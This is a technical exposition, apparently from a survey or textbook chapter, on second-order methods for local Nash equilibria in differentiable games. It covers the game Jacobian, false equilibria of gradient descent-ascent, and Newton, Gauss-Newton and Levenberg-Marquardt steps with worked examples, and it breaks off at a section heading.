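# Second-order methods for finding local Nash equilibria of differentiable games

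## Local Nash equilibria and the second derivatives that identify them

In a differentiable game, each player controls some continuous variables and tries to lower a cost that depends smoothly on everyone's variables. For example, two people who heat adjoining rooms each pay for their own energy, but heat passes through the wall, so each person's choice affects the other's costs. Robust optimisation, pursuit and evasion, and the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones) have the same form. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own variables. When the costs are not convex, a global equilibrium may not exist, and finding one is unrealistic in large problems. Most work therefore aims at a local Nash equilibrium, where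 no player can lower its cost by making a small change to its own variables.

The simplest way to look for a local Nash equilibrium is to have every player run gradient descent on its own cost. Second-order methods also use second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change from place to place. In ordinary minimisation, this extra information mainly speeds up the search. In a game, gradient descent can also settle at points that are not equilibria, and second derivatives are needed to detect this.

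### The game gradient and the game Jacobian

In an n-player game, player i chooses a vector zᵢ and has cost fᵢ(z), where z stacks the vectors of all players. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi et al., 2019) requires only that each cost have continuous second derivatives. It does not assume convexity, since the intended players are neural networks.

The game gradient stacks each player's gradient of its own cost with respect to its own variables:

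ω(z) = (∇₁f₁(z), …, ∇ₙfₙ(z)).

Letcher and colleagues call ω the "simultaneous gradient", while Foglia, Colao and Borzì (2026) call it the "game gradient" in *MultiLRSGA*. A critical point is a point where ω(z) = 0.

The game Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of ω. Its diagonal blocks are the own-player Hessians, which contain the second derivatives of each player's cost in that player's own variables. Its off-diagonal blocks describe how one player's gradient changes with another player's variables. If there is only one cost, J is an ordinary Hessian and therefore symmetric. With several costs, J is generally not symmetric, because the block that couples player 1 to player 2 comes from f₁ and the block in the transposed position comes from f₂.

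Much of the literature concerns two players with exactly opposed interests. In such a zero-sum game x minimises a function f(x, y) and y maximises it, so the cost of y is −f. Write P for the second derivatives of f in x, Q for those in y, and B for the mixed ones. Then

```
J = |  P     B |
    | −Bᵀ   −Q |
```

and the two own-player Hessians are P and −Q.

### When a critical point is an equilibrium

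A point z is a local Nash equilibrium if each player i has a neighbourhood of zᵢ in which no other choice lowers fᵢ while the other players stay put. Checking this directly means checking an inequality over an open set, which is intractable in general. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, replaced it with conditions on derivatives at the point itself:

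- Necessary: if z is a local Nash equilibrium, then ω(z) = 0 and every own-player Hessian is positive semidefinite, so no player's cost curves downward in any direction that player controls.
- Sufficient: if ω(z) = 0 and every own-player Hessian is positive definite, so that each cost curves strictly upward in its owner's variables, then z is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

The proof considers each player in turn and holds the others fixed. This leaves an ordinary minimisation problem, to which the standard second-derivative test applies. For a player who maximises a shared objective f, the same condition means that f curves strictly downward in that player's variables. Ratliff and colleagues call a point that passes the sufficient test a differential Nash equilibrium. We call these points strict local Nash equilibria.

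Second derivatives cannot determine whether a point that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one is a local Nash equilibrium. With costs f₁ = xy and f₂ = −xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can change its cost by moving alone. If x³ is added to f₁, as in an example from Letcher and colleagues, the origin is no longer an equilibrium because player 1 can lower its cost by moving to a slightly negative x. Yet ω and J at the origin are the same in both games, and both own-player Hessians are zero.

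A strict equilibrium also need not be isolated, unlike a minimum with a positive definite Hessian in ordinary minimisation. In the heating game of Ratliff and colleagues, the costs are u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Both own-player Hessians equal 1, and every point on the line u₁ = u₂ is a strict equilibrium. The Jacobian J there has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its determinant is zero. Adding εu₁ to the first cost, for any nonzero ε, removes every equilibrium. If J is invertible at a strict equilibrium, the inverse function theorem implies that the equilibrium is isolated and that it persists, slightly displaced, when the costs change a little. Ratliff and colleagues note that in almost all games J is invertible at every strict equilibrium.

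### When gradient steps converge to it

Simultaneous gradient steps update all players by z ← z − ηω(z), where η is the step size. In a zero-sum game this is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), where x takes a descent step on f and y takes an ascent step.

A critical point is attracting if the updates converge to it from every sufficiently close start. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition for both infinitely small and finite steps. Infinitely small steps give the flow dz/dt = −ω(z). Close to the critical point, the error e obeys de/dt = −Je, whose solutions decay if every eigenvalue λ of J has a positive real part. With one variable and J = 3, for instance, the error falls as exp(−3t). A finite step of size η instead multiplies the error by I − ηJ, so each eigenvalue 1 − ηλ must have absolute value below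 1. With J = 3 again, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the error by −0.5, so it shrinks, while a step size of 1 multiplies it by −2, so it grows.

Expanding the square shows how large a step may be:

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|², which is below 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2 Re(λ)/|λ|².

*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) derives this bound in an equivalent form. The bound implies that if the flow converges because all eigenvalues have positive real parts, sufficiently small finite steps converge too. If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, no step size gives convergence. For example, when f = xy, the eigenvalues are λ = ±i and the flow circles the equilibrium forever. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that each GDA step multiplies the squared distance to this equilibrium by 1 + η², so the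 iterates spiral outward.

Daskalakis and Panageas also prove that, for small enough steps, the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable critical point form a set of measure zero. So if GDA converges from a random starting point, it converges to an attracting point, apart from borderline cases. Whether GDA is a reliable way to find local Nash equilibria then depends on whether its attracting points are the same as the equilibria.

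A critical point that attracts the gradient flow need not be a local Nash equilibrium, because the two properties depend on different parts of J. The diagonal blocks determine whether a critical point is an equilibrium, while the eigenvalues of the whole matrix determine whether gradient steps converge to it. For example, in a zero-sum game with one variable per player, let J have rows (a, b) and (−b, d), where a and d are the players' own curvatures and b is the coupling. The point is a strict local Nash equilibrium if a > 0 and d > 0. It attracts the flow if the trace and the determinant are positive, that is, if a + d > 0 and ad + b² > 0. If a < 0, the point is not an equilibrium, but it still attracts the flow when d > −a and b² > −ad. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, use this construction to exhibit a continuum of zero-sum games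 with attracting critical points at which some player could lower its cost by moving alone.

Gradient steps can also move away from a strict local Nash equilibrium, though not in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose both players minimise the same cost x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. Each own-player curvature is 1, so the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium. J has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 3 and −1. Because of the negative eigenvalue, gradient steps from almost every starting point move away from the origin along the direction (1, −1). Mazumdar and colleagues found the same behaviour at the global equilibria of many randomly sampled linear quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning.

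### Splitting J into symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix has a unique decomposition J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 symmetric and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2 antisymmetric. In a two-player zero-sum game the mixed derivatives cancel in S and survive in A:

```
S = | P    0 |        A = |  0    B |
    | 0   −Q |            | −Bᵀ   0 |
```

So S is block diagonal and contains only the own-player Hessians, and A contains the coupling. In a general-sum game the cancellation fails, because the block of S that links players i and j is (Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢᵀ)/2, which is zero only if Jᵢⱼ = −Jⱼᵢᵀ. For the costs f₁ = xᵀMy and f₂ = xᵀNy, Letcher and colleagues obtain off-diagonal blocks (M + N)/2 in S and (M − N)/2 in A (up to sign and transposition). The restriction to two players also matters. Any n-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a player whose cost is minus the sum of the others' costs, so being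 zero-sum guarantees very little in a game with many players.

The split explains why strict equilibria of two-player zero-sum games always attract. Let v be an eigenvector of J of length 1, possibly complex, with conjugate transpose v*. Then λ = v*Jv = v*Sv + v*Av. The first term is real and the second purely imaginary, so Re(λ) = v*Sv. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, S is positive definite, so every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. The converse fails because v*Sv is a weighted average of curvatures. The coupling can make each eigenvector of J combine a direction of negative curvature in one player's cost with a direction of strongly positive curvature in the other's, making the average positive. In a general-sum game, S has off-diagonal blocks, which can make it indefinite even when every own-player Hessian is positive definite, as in the shared-cost example above.

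Researchers disagree about which points a method should find. Letcher and colleagues reject local Nash equilibria because, in games with a shared cost, some of them are saddle points that no one minimising that cost would accept. They prefer stable fixed points, where J is invertible and S is positive semidefinite. Mazumdar and colleagues consider convergence to anything other than a Nash equilibrium undesirable, because some player then has an incentive to deviate. This disagreement matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where S consists of the own-player Hessians. Apart from degenerate cases, the two definitions then give the same points, and both exclude false equilibria.

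If J is symmetric everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players are in effect descending one common function. If J is antisymmetric everywhere, it is a Hamiltonian game, and the flow conserves the length of ω. Although J can be split into symmetric and antisymmetric parts at each point, *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that a game's gradient is not in general the sum of the gradients of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

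### How fast is fast?

Three rates describe how fast the error eₖ after k steps shrinks near a solution. Convergence is linear if each step multiplies the error by roughly a fixed factor below 1, superlinear if that factor tends to zero, and quadratic if the new error is at most a constant C times the square of the old one. In the table, each starts from an error of 0.1.

| Step | Linear (factor 1/2) | Superlinear (factors 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) | Quadratic (C = 1) |
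|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0042 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 0.00083 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Quadratic convergence roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, but only once the iterate is close to the solution. If C = 10, the bound guarantees that an error of 0.01 falls to at most 0.001, but it doesn't guarantee that an error of 0.1 shrinks at all.

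In general, gradient steps converge linearly at best, at a rate that depends on the condition number κ. For a positive definite symmetric matrix, κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Minimising (x₁² + 100x₂²)/2, for example, has κ = 100. A step short enough for the steep direction is far too short for the flat one, so the best fixed step size multiplies the error by 99/101, or about 0.98, at each iteration. For zero-sum games, *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines κ = L/μ, where μ is the smallest own-player curvature and L bounds both the own-player curvatures and the coupling. Strong coupling can therefore make κ large even if each player's own curvature is the same in every direction.

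### Example 1: a true equilibrium that GDA reaches slowly

Let x minimise and y maximise

f(x, y) = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2.

Zhang and colleagues plot this function to illustrate slow convergence. With y fixed at 0, the function is x²/2, which the first player minimizes at x = 0. With x fixed at 0, it is −y²/2, which the second player maximizes at y = 0. The origin is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium, and because the curvatures are constant, it is also a global one. The game gradient is (x + 10y, −10x + y), and J has rows (1, 10) and (−10, 1) and eigenvalues 1 ± 10i.

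Here S is the identity and A is ten times a quarter-turn. Under the flow, the distance to the origin falls as e^(−t) however strong the coupling, while the point circles at 10 radians per unit of time. The rotational part of a finite step, however, follows the tangent of the circle and ends slightly outside it, and only a short step keeps this outward drift smaller than the inward pull. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 2η + 101η², so GDA diverges for any step size above 2/101, about 0.02. The best step size, 1/101, multiplies the distance by √(100/101) ≈ 0.995, a reduction of about 0.5% per iteration. At this step size, one turn around the origin takes 63 steps and removes 27% of the distance, and each further correct decimal digit takes about 463 steps. Without the coupling term, a single step with η = 1 would land on the equilibrium.

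*Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (2018) identifies two causes of trouble in J: eigenvalues with a large ratio of imaginary to real part, and eigenvalues with very different absolute values. Example 1 has only the first, since both its eigenvalues have the same absolute value. A sharper analysis in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) likewise attributes the slowness of GDA mainly to the size of the squared coupling relative to the own-player curvatures, a ratio that is 100 in Example 1.

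Updating y after x, using the new value of x, partly remedies the slow convergence without computing second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of steps needed near the solution from order κ² to order κ. In Example 1, where κ = 10, alternating steps of size 1/20 shrink the error by 5% per iteration in the long run, so each additional digit of accuracy takes about 45 steps. A second-order method has to justify its extra computation against that figure as well as against the 463 steps per digit for simultaneous updates.

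### Example 2: a false equilibrium that GDA reaches quickly

Now let x minimise and y maximise

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 3xy − 3y²/2.

The origin is again the only critical point. Player y cannot improve by moving alone from there, since f(0, y) = −3y²/2 is largest at y = 0. But with y at 0, player x's cost is −x²/2, which has its maximum at the origin, so x could lower it by moving in either direction. The own-player Hessians are −1 for x and 3 for y, so the origin fails even the necessary condition, and the game has no local Nash equilibrium.

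GDA converges to the origin all the same. J has rows (−1, 3) and (−3, 3), trace 2, determinant 6 and eigenvalues 1 ± i√5. Each eigenvector puts equal weight on the two players, so the real part is the plain average of −1 and 3. A few steps of size 1/6 from the point (1, 0) show what happens. At first x moves outward, as its own slope dictates, and the players reach (1.17, 0.50). But y climbs towards x, and once y exceeds x/3 the slope that x faces changes sign. The next points are (1.11, 0.83) and (0.88, 0.97), and the pair then spirals inward. With this step size, which is the best one, the error shrinks by about 9% per iteration in the long run. That is far faster than the approach to the genuine equilibrium of Example 1, so neither a vanishing gradient nor quick convergence is evidence of an equilibrium. (If x had to commit first and y replied, the origin would be a legitimate solution,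 a local minimax point in the terms of *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019).)

GDA can converge to a false equilibrium without circling it. In the game f = −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, from Daskalakis and Panageas, the eigenvalues of J are 0.2 and 0.55. Both are real and positive, so GDA converges to the origin without rotating, even though x is again at a maximum of its own cost there. Optimistic GDA, which steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, avoids GDA's outward spiral on f = xy. But Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for small steps, every critical point that is stable for GDA, including any false equilibrium, is also stable for optimistic GDA.

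Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) observe in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* that, in zero-sum games, the antisymmetric part A both causes the oscillation around true equilibria and stabilises false ones. Curvature information is therefore needed both to remove the slow circling of Example 1 and to reject points like the origin of Example 2. Newton's method, which solves the linearised equation ω = 0, jumps to the origin of either game in a single step, so it removes the circling entirely but does nothing to reject false equilibria.

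## Newton and Gauss-Newton steps on the stacked gradients

The condition ω(z) = 0 is a system with as many equations as unknowns. Newton's method replaces ω near the current point z with its linear approximation, ω(z) + J(z)d, and takes the step d that makes this approximation zero:

J(z)d = −ω(z), so d = −J(z)⁻¹ω(z).

If every cost is quadratic and J is invertible, as in Examples 1 and 2, the approximation is exact and one step reaches the critical point.

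### How the players move in a Newton step

With two players, the first row of the system is H₁d₁ + C₁d₂ = −g₁, where g₁ is player 1's gradient in its own variables, H₁ is its own-player Hessian, and C₁ is the matrix of mixed derivatives of f₁. Bueno, Haeser and Kolossoski (2022), in *A Jacobi-type Newton method for Nash equilibrium problems with descent guarantees*, interpret d₁ as the step that takes player 1 to the point where a quadratic model of its cost is flat, assuming that player 2 is about to move by d₂. The same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged, so each player responds to the other's next position rather than its current one.

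Newton's method can diverge if the players ignore the coupling term C₁. In Example 1, if each player applies Newton's method to its own cost with the other player held fixed, x moves to −10y and y moves to 10x, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 10 at every step. With C₁ included, the method reaches the equilibrium in one step.

The prediction is only linear, however, and can be badly wrong over a long step. Bueno and colleagues give an example with costs f₁ = x₁²/2 + (x₂ + 1)²x₁ and f₂ = (x₂ + 2)²/2, in which both players start at the origin. Player 2 moves to −2. The linear approximation predicts that this will change the slope of player 1's cost from 1 to −3, so player 1 increases x₁ by 3. But the slope at x₂ = −2 is again 1, so this move raises player 1's cost. In this game the next Newton step corrects the error and reaches the equilibrium (−1, −2), but in general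 the method is reliable only near a solution.

### Why convergence is quadratic near a solution

Let z* be a critical point where J is invertible, and let σ be the smallest singular value of J(z*). This is the smallest factor by which J(z*) stretches any vector, so the norm of J(z*)⁻¹ is 1/σ. Suppose J is Lipschitz with constant L near z*, meaning ‖J(z) − J(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖. Write e = z − z* for the current error and e⁺ for the error after one Newton step.

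1. Subtracting z* from both sides of the update gives e⁺ = e − J(z)⁻¹ω(z) = J(z)⁻¹[J(z)e − ω(z)].
2. Since ω(z*) = 0, the bracket is the error that the linear approximation at z makes in predicting ω at z*. Integrating J along the segment between the two points shows that its length is at most (L/2)‖e‖².
3. If ‖e‖ ≤ σ/(2L), then J(z) differs from J(z*) by at most σ/2. Its smallest singular value is therefore at least σ/2, and ‖J(z)⁻¹‖ ≤ 2/σ.

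Combining these,

‖e⁺‖ ≤ (L/σ)‖e‖² whenever ‖e‖ ≤ σ/(2L).

At the edge of this region, a step at least halves the error, so the iterates stay inside it and converge quadratically. Both the constant and the radius depend on the ratio L/σ, so the region of guaranteed fast convergence is small when the curvature changes quickly or J is close to singular.

Example 1 is too simple to show this behaviour, because its curvature is constant. Adding x³/3 to the objective gives

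f(x, y) = x³/3 + x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2,

which still has a strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin. Here L = 2 and σ = √101 ≈ 10.05, so the proof guarantees fast convergence from any start within about 2.5 of the origin. From (1, 0), the distance falls to 0.098, then 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, then 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. At the rates found for Example 1, simultaneous GDA would need about 6,000 steps for the same 13 digits, and alternating GDA nearly 600.

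### Newton's method converges to every kind of critical point

The proof requires J to be invertible but makes no assumption about the signs of the own-player Hessians. In *Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2019), Lipschitz derivatives and an invertible J guarantee local convergence to a stationary point, and a separate assumption that each player's own Hessian is positive definite ensures that this point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

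At a critical point, the derivative of the gradient update is I − ηJ, so the eigenvalues of J determine whether the point attracts. The derivative of the Newton update is I − J⁻¹J = 0 for any invertible J, so every critical point with an invertible J attracts, whether or not it is a local Nash equilibrium.

At the starting point (1, 0) in Example 2, the game gradient is (−1, −3) and the Newton step is (−1, 0), which lands exactly on the false equilibrium. Player x is minimizing f, but the step raises f from −1/2 to 0. It moves x to the flat point of its quadratic model, which is a maximum because x's own curvature is −1.

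GDA also converges to the origin in Example 2, but Newton's method can converge to points that repel GDA. The cubic game above has a second critical point at (−101, −1010), where x's own curvature is −201. J has a negative determinant there, hence one negative eigenvalue, so GDA moves away from this point for almost every nearby start. The Newton update for x simplifies to x ← x²/(101 + 2x) for any y. Newton's method therefore converges to this false equilibrium from every start with x below −50.5, and to the true one from every start with x above −50.5.

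Ordinary minimisation has the same difficulty. *Newton Optimization on Helmholtz Decomposition for Continuous Games* (2020) notes that Newton's method can converge to any critical point of a non-convex function. Bueno and colleagues warn that solving ω = 0 directly in a non-convex game may find maximisers or saddle points as often as minimisers. They replace each own-player Hessian with a positive definite matrix, so that each player's model has a minimum. They accept a step only if each player's move lowers that player's cost enough, given the other's predicted position. Otherwise they shorten the step and recompute its direction with weaker coupling.

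This favours equilibria but does not exclude false ones. If we replace x's curvature of −1 in Example 2 with +1 and start at (1, 0), the full steps go to (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) and so on towards the origin. At each step, each player lowers its cost against the other's predicted position.

### Gauss-Newton steps and the merit function

In a game, no player's cost measures overall progress, since one player's gain may be another's loss. A common substitute is the merit function

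m(z) = ½‖ω(z)‖²,

which is zero at critical points and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule, its gradient is Jᵀω. Differentiating again gives its Hessian,

∇²m = JᵀJ + Σᵢ ωᵢ∇²ωᵢ,

where the sum runs over the components of ω. Since ω already consists of first derivatives, the matrices ∇²ωᵢ contain third derivatives of the costs. The Gauss-Newton method leaves out the sum and keeps only JᵀJ. Equivalently, it chooses d to minimise the squared length of the linearised game gradient, ‖ω + Jd‖², which leads to

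JᵀJd = −Jᵀω.

If J is invertible, multiplying both sides by the inverse of Jᵀ leaves Jd = −ω. The undamped Gauss-Newton step is therefore the Newton step for ω = 0, and the convergence proof above applies unchanged. It differs from the Newton step for minimising m, which uses the full Hessian of m and so requires third derivatives.

Leaving out the sum does no harm near a critical point because each term contains a factor ωᵢ, which tends to zero. This is not always true when Gauss-Newton is used to fit a model to data, its more familiar use. The residuals, which take the place of ω, are then the differences between the model's predictions and the measurements, and even the best fit usually leaves some of them nonzero. Bergou, Diouane and Kungurtsev (2020), in *Convergence and Complexity Analysis of a Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for Inverse Problems*, prove quadratic convergence for a damped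 version when the residual at the solution is zero, but only linear convergence when it is small and nonzero. *Adaptive Hybrid Subspace Levenberg Marquardt Algorithm with Adequacy Monitor* (2026) likewise restricts its superlinear rate to zero or very small residuals. Every critical point of a game has zero residual by definition, so games always fall in the zero-residual case, which has the faster rates.

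Gupta and colleagues prove a quadratic bound for steps that use JᵀJ, as part of a method that rejects false equilibria. Their constant is KL/σ², where K is the Lipschitz constant of ω and σ is a lower bound on the singular values of J near the solution. With the same lower bound, the Newton argument gives L/(2σ), which is smaller by a factor of at least twice the condition number of J. The undamped Newton and Gauss-Newton steps are identical, so this difference comes from the proofs.

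In practice, the merit function m is mainly useful for testing long steps. Its slope along the Newton direction is (Jᵀω)ᵀd = −‖ω‖², which is negative away from critical points, so a short enough step in that direction always reduces m. But the test cannot distinguish true equilibria from false ones, because m is zero at both. Izmailov (2019) observed that, in ordinary optimisation, methods that monitor the squared residual do not favour minimisers over maximisers, and proposed monitoring the original objective instead, but a game with several cost functions has no single objective to monitor.

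### Damping and the rate of convergence

Far from a solution, the Newton step can be much too long, and it does not exist where J is singular. The Levenberg-Marquardt method adds a multiple of the identity to JᵀJ:

(JᵀJ + λI)d = −Jᵀω, with λ > 0.

This system always has exactly one solution. When λ is large, d is close to −Jᵀω/λ, a short gradient step on the merit function. If J is invertible, d approaches the Newton step as λ shrinks.

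The effect of damping on the rate follows from an exact formula for the new error:

e⁺ = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹[λe + Jᵀ(Je − ω)].

The first term in the bracket comes from damping. In a direction that J stretches by a factor s, it leaves a fraction λ/(s² + λ) of the error, and this fraction is largest for the smallest singular value. The second term comes from the curvature of ω, as in the Newton proof. Together they give

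‖e⁺‖ ≤ [λ/(σ² + λ)]‖e‖ + [L/(2σ)]‖e‖²,

where σ is now the smallest singular value of J at the current iterate. The outcome depends on how λ changes as the iterates approach the solution:

- If λ stays fixed, the first term dominates and convergence is linear, with factor λ/(σ² + λ).
- If λ tends to zero, so does this factor, and convergence is superlinear.
- If λ = c‖ω‖ for a constant c, then λ is at most cK‖e‖. The first term is then at most (cK/σ²)‖e‖², and convergence is quadratic.

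*Local convergence of the Levenberg–Marquardt method under Hölder metric subregularity* (Ahookhosh, Aragón Artacho and colleagues, 2017) obtains the quadratic rate for damping proportional to any power of ‖ω‖ from 1 to 2. It assumes only that the distance to the nearest solution is at most a constant times ‖ω‖, so J need not be invertible.

In Example 1, JᵀJ = 101 I, so each step multiplies the error in every direction by λ/(101 + λ), and the iterates move in a straight line to the equilibrium. The table shows their distance from the equilibrium, starting at 1.

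| Step | λ = 101 | λ = 1 | λ = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | λ = ‖ω‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0.125 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With λ = 1, each step leaves about 1% of the error, so convergence is only linear but gains about two digits of accuracy per step. Damping proportional to ‖ω‖ is slower at first, because ω starts out large, but it is ahead by the third step. The choice λ = 1 works well here because σ² is 101. If σ were 0.1, the same damping would leave 99% of the error in the worst direction after each step, and the method would be about as slow as GDA is on this example.

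Bergou and colleagues explain that convergence from distant starts may require a very large damping parameter λ, but fast convergence near the solution requires λ to go to zero. The original Levenberg-Marquardt method did not allow this. Their version sets λ = μ‖ω‖² and adjusts μ by comparing the actual reduction in the merit function with the reduction that the linearised model predicted. If the actual reduction is too small relative to the prediction, the method rejects the step and increases μ.

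Levenberg-Marquardt methods can still converge superlinearly when the linear system is solved only approximately. Symoens, Rahimi and Ahookhosh (2025), in *Inexact Levenberg-Marquardt methods under Hölder metric subregularity*, prove this when the residual is at most a fixed fraction, below one half, of λ‖d‖.

### Solutions where J is singular

Damping also helps when equilibria are not isolated. *The Levenberg-Marquardt method*, a review of the convergence theory, describes the method as a way to regularise Newton's method when solutions may be singular or non-isolated. In the heating game of Ratliff and colleagues, for example, every point on the line u₁ = u₂ is a strict local Nash equilibrium. J has singular values 2 and 0, so the Newton step does not exist. A Levenberg-Marquardt step moves perpendicular to the line and multiplies the distance from it by λ/(4 + λ). From (2, 0) with λ =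 1, the first step reaches (1.2, 0.8), and later steps approach (1, 1), the equilibrium nearest the starting point. Since ‖ω‖ is twice the distance to the line, the condition used by Ahookhosh and colleagues holds, and damping proportional to ‖ω‖ gives quadratic convergence.

An isolated solution with a singular J is harder. For a single player with cost x⁴/4, the minimum at zero is isolated but fails the strict second-derivative test. Here ω = x³ and J = 3x², so each Newton step multiplies x by 2/3 and convergence is only linear. Ahookhosh and colleagues show that when J is Lipschitz, the best possible bound on the distance to such a solution is of the order of the square root of ‖ω‖. Their theorem on superlinear convergence needs a tighter bound, so it does not apply.

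Constraints make singularity more common. Kanzow and Steck (2016), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, note that singularity arises when players share constraints, which makes fast second-order methods hard to design. *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2024) gives conditions under which a constrained equilibrium is isolated and moves only slightly when the costs change. This property is central to the local convergence of Newton-type methods.

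### Two costs of working with JᵀJ

The singular values of JᵀJ are the squares of those of J, so its condition number is the square of J's. In Example 2, J has singular values of about 5.16 and 1.16, which give a condition number of 4.4 for J and 19.7 for JᵀJ. That increase is harmless, but if J has condition number 10⁸, JᵀJ has condition number 10¹⁶. In double precision, which carries about 16 digits, solving Jd = −ω directly would still give about eight correct digits, while forming JᵀJ first could leave none.

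Poor conditioning also affects iterative solvers. The conjugate gradient method, a standard choice for symmetric positive definite systems, typically needs a number of iterations proportional to the square root of the condition number. For JᵀJ, that square root is the condition number of J. Damping helps by adding λ to every eigenvalue of JᵀJ, but it slows the approach to the solution. Symoens and colleagues use LSQR, an iterative method that needs only products with J and Jᵀ. It avoids much of the loss of accuracy because it never forms JᵀJ, but its convergence still depends on the condition number.

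The other drawback is that the merit function can have minima that are not critical points of the game. Its gradient Jᵀω is zero when ω = 0, but it can also be zero for a nonzero ω if J is singular. For example, a single player minimizing x³/3 + x has ω = x² + 1, which is never zero, so the player can always do better by decreasing x. Yet the merit function ½(x² + 1)² has a minimum at x = 0.

At this false minimum, J = 2x = 0, so JᵀJ = 0. The true curvature of the merit function there is 2, which comes entirely from the term that Gauss-Newton omits. The undamped step, −(x² + 1)/(2x), becomes arbitrarily long as x approaches zero, so the iterates do not settle. Damping can make them converge to the wrong point. With λ fixed at 4, each step roughly halves a small x, so the method converges to x = 0, where the player's slope is 1.

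Proofs of convergence from distant starting points have to allow for points where Jᵀω is zero but ω is not. Bergou and colleagues prove that Jᵀω tends to zero, which does not imply that ω does. Gupta and colleagues exclude such points by assuming that Jᵀ never maps a nonzero ω to zero. They acknowledge that their own experiments violate this assumption, although their methods still performed well.

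A solver can easily detect a spurious minimum, because ‖ω‖ stops decreasing while still well above zero. A false equilibrium needs a further check, since ‖ω‖ reaches zero there too. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026), a Python library for games with constraints, minimises the squared residual of all players' first-order conditions with methods such as Levenberg-Marquardt. Bemporad warns that when the usual convexity and regularity assumptions fail, a zero residual does not guarantee an equilibrium. The solver can then compute each player's best response to the others and compare it with the solution found. In a game without constraints, checking the signs of the own-player Hessians is a local test that takes less computation.

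### Three matrices that share the name Gauss-Newton

In work on games and machine learning, "Gauss-Newton" can refer to three different matrices.

The matrix used so far is JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the whole game gradient. It includes the coupling between players and approximates the Hessian of the merit function, not of any player's cost.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix approximates the own-player Hessian of one player, typically a neural network. Suppose the player's cost is ℓ(u(x)), where u(x) is the network's output and ℓ is a convex loss. If G is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the player's parameters, the own-player Hessian is

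Gᵀ(∇²ℓ)G + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂uₖ)∇²uₖ.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is the first term, which is positive semidefinite because ℓ is convex. This is convenient in minimisation because it gives directions that do not lead uphill. In a game, however, the matrix leaves out the negative curvature needed to recognise a false equilibrium. In Example 2 with y = 0, player x's cost is −x²/2, which we can write as ℓ(u) = −u/2 with u = x². Here ∇²ℓ = 0, so the approximation is 0, while the true curvature is −1.

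The outer-product matrix averages ggᵀ over training examples, where g is the gradient of the cost on one example, so it needs only first derivatives. If the cost is the negative log-likelihood of a probabilistic model and the examples follow that model's distribution, the expected outer product equals the expected Hessian. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For a single squared error r²/2, the ordinary Gauss-Newton curvature is (r′)², but the outer product is r²(r′)². At r = 0.01, the outer product is smaller by a factor of 10,000.

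| Matrix | What it approximates | Coupling between players | Can it show negative own-player curvature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JᵀJ | Hessian of ½‖ω‖² | Included | No |
| Generalised Gauss-Newton | One player's own Hessian | Left out | No |
| Average of ggᵀ | One player's own Hessian, for likelihood costs | Left out | No |

Stacking all players' gradients into one vector g and averaging the outer products ggᵀ does not recover the game Jacobian J. Each ggᵀ is symmetric, so their average cannot contain the antisymmetric part of J, which holds all the coupling between the players in a two-player zero-sum game. A proof of a quadratic rate for steps with JᵀJ therefore does not cover methods that use J or the average of ggᵀ instead.

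## What a Hessian-vector product costs

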